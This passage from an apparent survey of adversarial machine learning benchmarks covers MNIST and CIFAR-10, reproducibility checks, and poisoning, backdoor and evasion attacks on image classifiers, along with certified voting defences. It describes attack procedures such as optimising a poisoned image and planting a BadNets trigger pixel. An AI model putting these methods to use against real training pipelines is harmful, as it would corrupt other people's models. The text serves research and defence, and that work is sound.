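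LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections so that the training and test data would be alike. They put digits written by 250 students in the training set and those written by the other 250 in the test set, then added census digits until each set had 60,000. They scaled every digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placed it in a 28 × 28 image, with its centre of gravity in the middle. The NIST originals were pure black and white, and shrinking them produced some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. Most pixels stayed black or white, which later made some defences look better than they were.

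The full test set had 60,000 digits, but LeCun and colleagues published only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to handle them all comfortably. The other 50,000 were later lost.

### The recovery of the lost test digits

Yadav and Bottou recovered the 50,000 lost digits 25 years later. They wrote a program that followed the published description, compared its output with the real MNIST training images and corrected the program until nearly all of them matched. In the final version, called QMNIST, no pixel in a typical image differs from the original by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, although about 0.25% of the training images are shifted by a whole pixel. QMNIST includes the recovered digits and identifies the writer of every digit.

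The reconstruction also showed that students wrote the first 5,001 digits of the official test set, and only 48 census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are so neat that they cause few errors, so an overall error of 1% probably means nearly 2% on the students' digits. In most of the training file, students' digits alternate with census digits in their original order. Half of any batch of consecutive images therefore tends to come from one person, and Yadav and Bottou advise shuffling the file first. The reconstruction also found a rounding mistake that places the average digit half a pixel off centre. The official test set has the same mistake, so models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on it.

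The recovered digits let researchers check whether the field had overused the test set. Hundreds of papers had reported results on the same 10,000 images, which created the risk of repeated tuning that Salzberg described. Yadav and Bottou trained models on the official training set and tested them on both the official test digits and the recovered ones.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 (%) | Error on the recovered 50,000 (%) |
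|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5, an early image network | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best of four models from an online contest | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every model did worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking stayed the same except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which were nearly equal to begin with, swapped places. Overuse may not explain the whole gap, since the 48 employees in the official test set may have neater handwriting than the others. The gap is at most 0.4 percentage points in the table, far smaller than the drop in accuracy from a strong attack.

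Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking of models to testing them on the same images. Suppose one model makes 200 errors and another makes 170, with 40 errors that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The second model's lead would remain statistically significant even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin of error around the first model's 2% is ±0.5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from the second model's 1.7%.

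### One false digit among 100

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used MNIST for one of the best-known early poisoning attacks. A support vector machine is a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two classes. In its linear form, it uses the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The researchers trained it to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. The attacker knows the training data and creates a false example like this:

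1. The attacker copies an image of one digit, such as a 7, and labels it as the other, a 1.
2. The attacker trains the classifier with this image included, then calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss on 500 separate validation images.
3. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

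The attack gradually blurs the two digits together. The bottom of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8. In the example runs, a single false image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label alone raised it much less.

These results depend heavily on the size of the training set. It had only 100 images, so one false image was about 1% of the data, but it would be 0.008% of all the ones and sevens in MNIST. Training moves the boundary to accommodate a false image only if this lowers the total loss. In a set of 100, few genuine images lie close to the boundary, so moving it adds little loss. With 130 times as many images, the same move would add roughly 130 times as much loss, and the total would be lower if the false image stayed on the wrong side. A linear classifier with 784 weights can also usually fit any labels on 100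 images.

The example runs were also unusually successful. In a later experiment with the same training size, reported in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the attacker needed at least 4 to 6% of the training data to reach an error of 15 to 20%.

Suya and colleagues criticize early tests for using "significantly subsampled" versions of MNIST. Their own test used all the ones and sevens and let the attacker add about 390 images, or 3%. The best of four more recent attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points, although the classifier had no defence. Other pairs, such as 4 and 9, are easier to poison, partly because the two digits look more alike. On all ten digits, the attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) nearly doubled the error of a linear model by adding less than 6%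 false examples.

### Ones and sevens: a limit on the damage

The ones and sevens have become a separate benchmark, often called MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on it. Its two classes suit the many methods that handle only binary classification, and the full subset is large enough to avoid the problem of tiny training sets.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, used MNIST to calculate how much damage any attacker could do to a classifier that removes outliers before training. Their filter applies two rules. The sphere rule discards an image that is too far from the average image of its class. The slab rule does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

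The filter limits the damage from an attack by restricting where the attacker can place false images. Suppose a fixed linear classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on any image that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30 images for every 100 clean ones, the classifier's total loss, divided by the number of clean images, is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. Training chooses the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total, divided the same way, is also at most 0.06, whatever images the attacker adds. The clean images account for only part of this loss, and each misclassified image has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 6% of the clean images.

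Each fixed classifier gives a different limit, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest one. Their algorithm finds the worst image that would pass the filter, adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss on that image, and repeats. These images also form an attack, which shows how much damage is actually possible. On the ones and sevens, the limit on the training loss nearly matched the loss from this attack.

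With 30% poison, about 3,900 images, no attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the test error above 4%, and their calculated limit was 7%. The limit is approximate because it assumes that test error is close to training error. It also assumes that the clean images the filter discards have little effect on the model, although their suggested thresholds remove about 30% of the data.

The most unrealistic assumption is that the filter knows the true average of each class. A real defender has to calculate the averages from data that may already contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested this case, in which the 30% attack raised the error from 1% to 40%. The attacker places a large group of false images to shift one class average. This rotates the line along which the slab rule measures distance, so images far outside the old limits fall within the new ones. With up to 5% poison,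 the attacker couldn't do this effectively, and the ones and sevens remained safe.

The researchers did not require the false points on this dataset to have valid pixel values. The 7% limit still covers attackers who must submit valid images, since they have fewer options, but the 40% figure may overstate what those attackers could achieve.

The ones and sevens are also an easy case to defend. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true averages. Reviews have 89,527 features, one for each word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker can change a great deal without leaving the permitted region. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) also found that similar filters were sufficient for the ones and sevens but could not guarantee protection for IMDB or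 for emails from the company Enron.

### A backdoor in the corner of the image

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to demonstrate a backdoor on MNIST. In their scenario, a customer pays someone to train a neural network and checks it on private test data. A malicious trainer must deliver a network that passes this check but makes errors when a trigger appears in the input.

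The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one version of the attack, the trigger was meant to make the network read one particular digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5, and they tested all 90 combinations. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

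Another version of the attack trained the network to add one to any digit with the trigger. The network did this for more than 99% of those digits, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack. A customer who tests only on clean images would have no reason to suspect an attack. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images had the trigger.

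MNIST's design made this task easy. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner was always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. The trigger always appeared in the same place, and some of the network's filters, which respond to small patterns in the image, had specialized in detecting it. The researchers called MNIST a "toy" benchmark and used it mainly to understand how the attack works.

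They then tried a harder case, US traffic signs photographed from a car, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Unlike the MNIST network, it had no filters dedicated to the trigger, probably because the signs appeared at many sizes and angles. A defence that looks for such filters might therefore work on MNIST but fail on traffic signs.

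The trainer in this scenario also has more power than an attacker who only contributes data. In some cases Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to make the attack work, which a contributor of images usually couldn't do.

### Pixels that are almost black or white

Evasion research on MNIST usually limits how much the attacker may change each pixel, commonly to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, presented the best-known defence against such attacks, adversarial training. At each step of training, a program searches for the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss, and the network learns from the changed images with their correct labels. Networks trained this way correctly classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the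 strongest attacks tried.

A much simpler method, rounding each pixel to black or white before classification, achieves a large part of this on MNIST. With the threshold at 0.5, a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 rounds back to 0, and a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 rounds back to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can therefore flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves the attacker about 47 of the 784 pixels.

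Rounding pixels to black or white barely affects ordinary accuracy on MNIST because the digits stay readable, whereas most photographs would lose a lot of detail. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found that a layer of thresholds gave nearly the best known robustness on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. It also cites evidence that networks learn such thresholds by themselves during adversarial training on MNIST. A high robustness score on MNIST may therefore reflect thresholding, which works only on images whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

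Rounding also protects against only one kind of change. It doesn't remove the BadNets trigger, because a white pixel in the corner stays white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* compared a network that rounds its inputs with Madry and colleagues' network and found them similarly robust to small changes in every pixel. When the researchers also rotated the digits by 20 degrees and flipped five random pixels, the accuracy of both networks fell below 50%.

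### Ten broken detectors

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them.

Their attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign a particular wrong label. To model an attacker who knows about the detector, they added a penalty for images the detector would flag, so the search finds changes that fool both the network and the detector. They measured the size of a change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Turning four black pixels white gives a distance of 2.

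The table shows how much four of the detectors increased the average change an attacker needed.

| Detector | Distance on MNIST | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | – |
| An extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | Distance rises by less than 5% |
| A second network that inspects the image | 2.31 | Distance rises by less than 5% |
| A comparison with training images of the same class | 3.81 | Fails even if the attacker ignores the detector |
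| Repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off | 3.68 | Distance rises fivefold, to 1.1 |

On MNIST, people start to notice the changes at a distance near 4. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained invisible even with the best detector, which switches off random parts of the network. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they hadn't completely broken.

Results on MNIST can be misleading. One detector flags an image if the network's internal response to it is unlike its response to training images with the same label. It was the most effective detector on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the adversarial example as more typical than the original image 80% of the time.

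Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, depended on the black border around the digits. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, starting with those that vary most across the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that the last patterns contributed unusually strongly to adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels at the edge are almost always exactly 0, and the last patterns consist mostly of those pixels. Ordinary attacks turn the border very slightly grey. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was black, and an attacker can easily keep it black. The difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

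Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers not to evaluate a defence on MNIST alone. Defences that earlier papers had tested only on MNIST were typically even weaker or useless on CIFAR-10, or couldn't classify its photographs accurately even without an attack. Carlini and Wagner also recommended testing with adaptive attacks. The detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when attackers didn't know about it, but none when they did.

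### The search for a robust digit classifier

MNIST was too easy to prove that a defence works, but as of 2018 no defence had fully succeeded even there. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) considered the problem solved only if a model classified at least 99% of clean digits correctly and its adversarial examples looked ambiguous to people. For example, a change that made the model misread a 4 as a 9 would have to make the digit look partly like a 9. The network from Madry and colleagues failed this test. It misclassified images that people could still read easily, and it confidently classified some meaningless noise as digits.

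Schott and colleagues proposed a different kind of model, called analysis by synthesis, which trains a separate image generator for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the closest image each generator can produce, then chooses the digit whose generator matches best. A small change to the input should only slightly change how well each generator can match it. A second version also rounds each pixel to black or white.

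They attacked each model in many ways and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. The table gives the percentage of digits that each model still classified correctly under three limits: a change of at most 0.3 to each pixel, a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5, and changes of any size to at most 12 pixels.

| Model | No attack | 0.3 per pixel | Distance 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
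| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Madry and colleagues | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

No model did well under all three limits. The adversarially trained network was best against the attack it had been trained on and worst against changes to a few pixels. A typical successful attack of that kind altered only four pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4, and the network usually still classified the digit correctly. But a change with a distance of only 1.4, concentrated on the right pixels, was enough to make it misclassify half the digits.

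The choice of limit also affects the ranking. Rounding seems clearly worse than adversarial training at a limit of 0.3 (64% compared with 88%), but fooling the model on half the digits took a change of 0.34 per pixel for both, which explains why *Ensemble Adversarial Training* could call them similar. At a limit of 0.35, analysis by synthesis with rounding would have comfortably beaten adversarial training.

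The new model's own results need caution because its structure makes it hard to attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the prediction, but this model's internal search prevents them from calculating it directly. Schott and colleagues used estimated gradients and designed an attack specifically for their model, but acknowledged that a better one might exist. They also proved that, on average, no change with a Euclidean distance below 0.69 can alter the prediction of the version without rounding, whereas the best attacks typically needed 2.3. The method did not transfer well to photographs. In a first test on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 54% without any attack.

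Later work showed that a model can also be too resistant to change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examined a model that rounds its inputs and so is unaffected by changes of up to about 0.5 in almost every pixel. Changes of that size can add a grey stroke that makes people read a different digit, but the model rounds the stroke away and confidently gives its original answer. The usual measure rates the model as highly robust because its prediction stays the same, even though that prediction is now wrong. A limit of 0.5 per pixel is therefore too large for MNIST, because it allows changes that should alter the answer.

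Researchers continued to build defences on rounding. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) observed that attacks often altered the black background and that undoing those changes restored the correct label. It combined rounding with adversarial training. Researchers also still often tested federated defences on MNIST, dividing the digits among simulated clients.

By November 2026, researchers were also studying attacks on the threshold used to turn pixels into bits. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that look up bit patterns in memory tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights. These networks must convert every pixel to bits, so a tiny change can matter if it pushes a pixel across a threshold. The MNIST experiments start with random noise, then vary the conversion while keeping the rest of the model fixed,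 and finally test attacks that query the model repeatedly or are developed on a substitute model. Random noise alone would be a poor test because it rarely pushes the right pixels across the threshold together, while an attacker can search for those pixels.

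## CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs

CIFAR-10 is the usual next test for a method that works on MNIST. Its ten classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images of each. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton named it after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. The classes don't overlap. Krizhevsky explains that "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups.

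The photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built that collection by entering about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, into search engines and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. Many of the images had little to do with the search term, so Krizhevsky's team paid students to pick out the photographs that clearly showed one object of the right class. The team then checked their choices and removed near-duplicates.

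The mix of images within a class can still be odd. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, traced each image back to its search term. The most common term for airplanes was "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" came third.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in summer 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane reported in *Large image datasets* (2020) that some of its categories were offensive. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur, other labels included "child molester", and some photographs had been taken up women's skirts without their consent. The makers apologized and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

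In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns. They did not try to clean the collection because it was too large to inspect and its images were often too small for people to recognize. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that a few bad images had cancelled out the advantage of the collection's size.

CIFAR-10 is still available. None of its classes describes people, and students looked at the images before including them, so it probably has far fewer problems of this kind. But researchers can no longer legitimately get more photographs from the same source. Two of the checks described below depended on that source.

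### Duplicates, wrong labels and a new test set

Some near-copies remain in CIFAR-10 despite the effort to remove them. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. Most pairs were the same photograph with a different crop or colour balance. ResNet-110, a neural network, correctly classified every test image that had a copy in the training set, although its error on the whole test set was 5.3%.

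Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and only two nearly equal networks swapped places in the ranking. Some of this rise probably occurred because the new photographs were harder than average, not because the duplicates were gone. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after the change, which means it misclassified about 16% of the new photographs, three times its usual rate. If the new photographs had been of average difficulty, the error would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

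Wrong labels are rarer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 275 suspicious test images and showed each to five people. For 54 of them, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three people agreed with the given label. A majority agreed on a specific correction for only 18 of the 54, and many of the others may just be too blurry to identify. The same method confirmed 15 wrong labels in MNIST's test set. The true numbers may be higher, since nobody checked the images the program didn't flag. Correcting or removing the errors did not change the ranking of the models.

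Recht and colleagues tested whether years of repeated tuning had made scores on CIFAR-10 misleading. They collected about 2,000 new photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search terms. One researcher chose images using the students' original instructions, and another reviewed the choices, as Krizhevsky's team had done. Recht's team didn't run any model on the new images until the set was complete. The table shows some results from a later, larger comparison in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019).

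| Model | Accuracy on the original test set (%) | Accuracy on the new test set (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, a method without deep learning | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| cuda-convnet, an early image network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| VGG with 15 layers | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
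| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |

The margin of error on 2,000 images is about one point, so chance cannot explain these drops. Repeated tuning on the test set is also an unlikely cause. The newest models had benefited most from years of it, so they should have lost the most accuracy on new images, but they lost the least. On average, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore suspect that the new photographs are slightly harder.

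As on MNIST, the models' ranking was much more reliable than their scores, but the scores changed far more than they had on MNIST. The VGG network's error rose from 7% to 15% without any attacker, which is more damage than many poisoning attacks do. A reported error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform on other photographs.

### Feature collision: a frog that resembles an airplane

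*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses CIFAR-10 for a form of targeted poisoning that leaves every label correct. The attacker wants a network to misclassify one image, the target. The attacker knows the network's weights but not the training data, and cannot change the target or the labels.

The attack exploits the way image networks are built. The last layer is a linear classifier, and the layers before it convert the pixels into a list of numbers, the image's internal features. If two images have nearly the same internal features, the last layer gives them the same class, even if they look nothing alike to a person. To make a network mistake a certain airplane for a frog, the attacker proceeds as follows:

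1. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a frog, called the base image.
2. The attacker changes its pixels until its internal features nearly match those of the airplane, but keeps the changes small enough that people still see a frog.
3. The attacker puts the image online, where the victim collects it and correctly labels it "frog".
4. The victim trains the network, which learns to classify the false frog's internal features as "frog". The airplane has almost the same features, so the network classifies it as a frog too.

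In step 2, the attacker looks for the image x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², where t is the target (the airplane), b is the base image (the frog) and f gives an image's internal features. The first term is small when x's features match the airplane's, and the second is small when its pixels match the frog's. β sets how much the second term counts.

Both parts can be small at once because an image has many pixels. Suppose one internal feature adds or subtracts each of the 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction, which nobody would notice, shifts the feature by about 31.

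The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network trained by someone else and retrains only the last layer on a small dataset. Shafahi and colleagues ran it 1,099 times on photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a larger collection, with a different target each time. Each run added one false image to about 1,800 real ones, and every run succeeded. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so the victim would hardly notice. But the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit almost any set of labels. The early attack by Biggio and colleagues on 100 MNIST digits had the same advantage.

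On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, which made the attack much harder. The network could change its early layers so that the false frog's internal features moved back toward those of real frogs, while the airplane's stayed where they were. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the airplane into each false frog and used 50 of them, about 0.1% of the training set. The attack then succeeded up to 60% of the time. However, the network had already been fully trained on clean images, and the false frogs were present only for ten more passes.

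### Four attacks under different conditions

Data poisoning attacks are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, training method and limit on pixel changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced four of them on CIFAR-10 under roughly their original conditions, then changed the conditions one at a time.

Two of the four attacks were feature collision and the convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which surrounds the target with several poisoned images so that its internal features are a weighted average of theirs. The other two were backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts images so that their content is hard to learn, then adds a small patch for the network to learn instead. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images the internal features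 of images with the patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

The table shows how often each attack made the network assign the target to the attacker's chosen class, usually over 100 trials. SGD is the most common way of training image networks. CIFAR-100 is a sister dataset with 100 other classes.

| Condition | Feature collision (%) | Convex polytope (%) | Clean-label backdoor (%) | Hidden-trigger backdoor (%) |
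|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| SGD, normalized data and data augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| The victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network first trained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's network differs from the attacker's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Data augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images on each pass, so the network rarely sees exactly the image the attacker designed. Nearly everyone who trains image networks does this to improve accuracy. Augmentation greatly weakened all four attacks. The paper's text gives 19% rather than 12% for the convex polytope attack.

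Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, another common method. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and augmentation, but not for feature collision, which succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with SGD, a difference that could be due to chance. Feature collision's drop from 92% therefore probably comes from the changes to the data.

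Some of the apparent strength of the original feature collision attack also came from its victim network, a variant of the older AlexNet that few developers would use. The network classified only 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With SGD, normalized data and augmentation, the same network reached 86%, and ResNet-18 reached 95%.

The attacks also depend on knowing the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the target with its mirror image, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and the convex polytope attack 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a certain car can't know in advance what photograph it will take. The poisoned images were also sometimes conspicuous. Feature collision made one cat unrecognizable.

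### Training from scratch

Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a standard test with randomly chosen targets and pixel changes of at most 8/255. They also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. The test has two versions, and the attacker controls 1% of the data in each. In the transfer learning version, the network first trains on CIFAR-100, then retrains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other version, the network trains from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of them poisoned.

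| Attack | Transfer learning, known network (%) | Transfer learning, unknown network (%) | From scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0 |

Five of the six attacks almost never worked when the network trained from scratch. A network with a 5% error rate puts a random image into a particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time, so success rates of 1 or 2% are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. Elsewhere the paper gives lower transfer learning figures for four of the attacks, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision against a known network.

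Witches' Brew is the exception. It designs false images that push the network's weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The attacker used ResNet-18 to design the images, and the attack succeeded 45% of the time on that network, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG-11. Training from scratch therefore doesn't protect a network by itself, and the low success rate of older attacks is weak evidence of safety.

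Attackers can also do better against an unknown network by designing the false images on several networks instead of one. When 250 of the 2,500 images were false, this raised the success rate of feature collision from 17% to 69%.

To estimate how many images an attacker could insert, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 images. The 500 false images in the test are 10% of one class, so an attacker would need to control roughly one leading source for that class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, 10% of one class would be only 0.01% of the data.

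### The same poisoning rate at different dataset sizes

An attack's success also depends on the size of the training set, even at the same poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to all 50,000. The table gives the success rates.

| Training images | False images | Feature collision (%) | Convex polytope (%) | Clean-label backdoor (%) | Hidden-trigger backdoor (%) |
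|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

The convex polytope is the most successful of the four attacks with 500 training images and the least successful with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor goes from least to most successful. Testing at only one size could support either ranking. This experiment used each attack's original conditions, which differed, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it under identical conditions, the success rates still didn't follow a common trend. A paper should therefore report the number of poisoned images and the size of the training set as well as the percentage poisoned.

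### Deep Partition Aggregation: a guarantee from votes

Experiments like these can't rule out a stronger attack. The voting defence with 11 spam filters described earlier can do so within a limit, and *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied this idea to neural networks. It assigns examples to parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that converts each training example and its label into a number from 0 to k − 1, where k is the number of parts. Training must be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. If two classes tie in the vote, the class listed first wins.

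Suppose the winning class gets n₁ votes and another class gets n₂. As with the spam filters, each inserted or deleted example can change only one vote. In the worst case, a model switches from the winner to the other class, which reduces the gap between them by two. After r changes, the gap is at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The prediction can't change as long as this number is positive, or zero if the winner wins ties. The certificate is the largest r that meets this condition against every other class.

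For example, if 130 of 250 models vote for "frog" and 111 for "cat", the gap is 19. Nine changes reduce it to 1 at worst, and a tenth could reverse the result, so the certificate covers nine. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, because the altered image may end up in a different part. The certificate therefore covers four altered images.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 images inserted into the training set on MNIST (over 0.8% of the set), but only nine on CIFAR-10 (0.018%).

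The difference comes from how much data a model needs. Tolerating 500 changes requires a gap of about 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 models, each with no more than 60 digits to learn from. That is enough to recognize many digits. Tolerating nine changes on CIFAR-10 requires a gap of at least 18 votes, and so at least 18 models, each with fewer than 2,800 photographs. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs and got only 60 to 69% accuracy. Eighteen models would be enough only if they all agreed, and models that make so many errors rarely do, so a real defender needs more models, each with even less data.

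Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned frog images, well over the limit of nine, so the vote might still withstand them but is not guaranteed to.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate applies to backdoors only if the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. Using a trigger that does fool them is an evasion attack, which this defence doesn't address.

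Levine and Feizi also made a version that defends against attackers who can change only labels. Because the images can't be altered, every model can learn from all of them without labels, and it uses labels only from its own part of the training data.

### Later voting defences

Later methods are designed to give each model more data without giving the attacker more influence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models. One false image then reaches several models, but there are also more models in total. These models often disagree, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting one that already votes for the runner-up. Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate assumes that each false image flips a vote for the winner, so Finite Aggregation can often certify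 a larger attack.

Another method, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Hash Bagging is meant to improve guarantees for many test images together, since one set of false images may be unable to change all the predictions at once.

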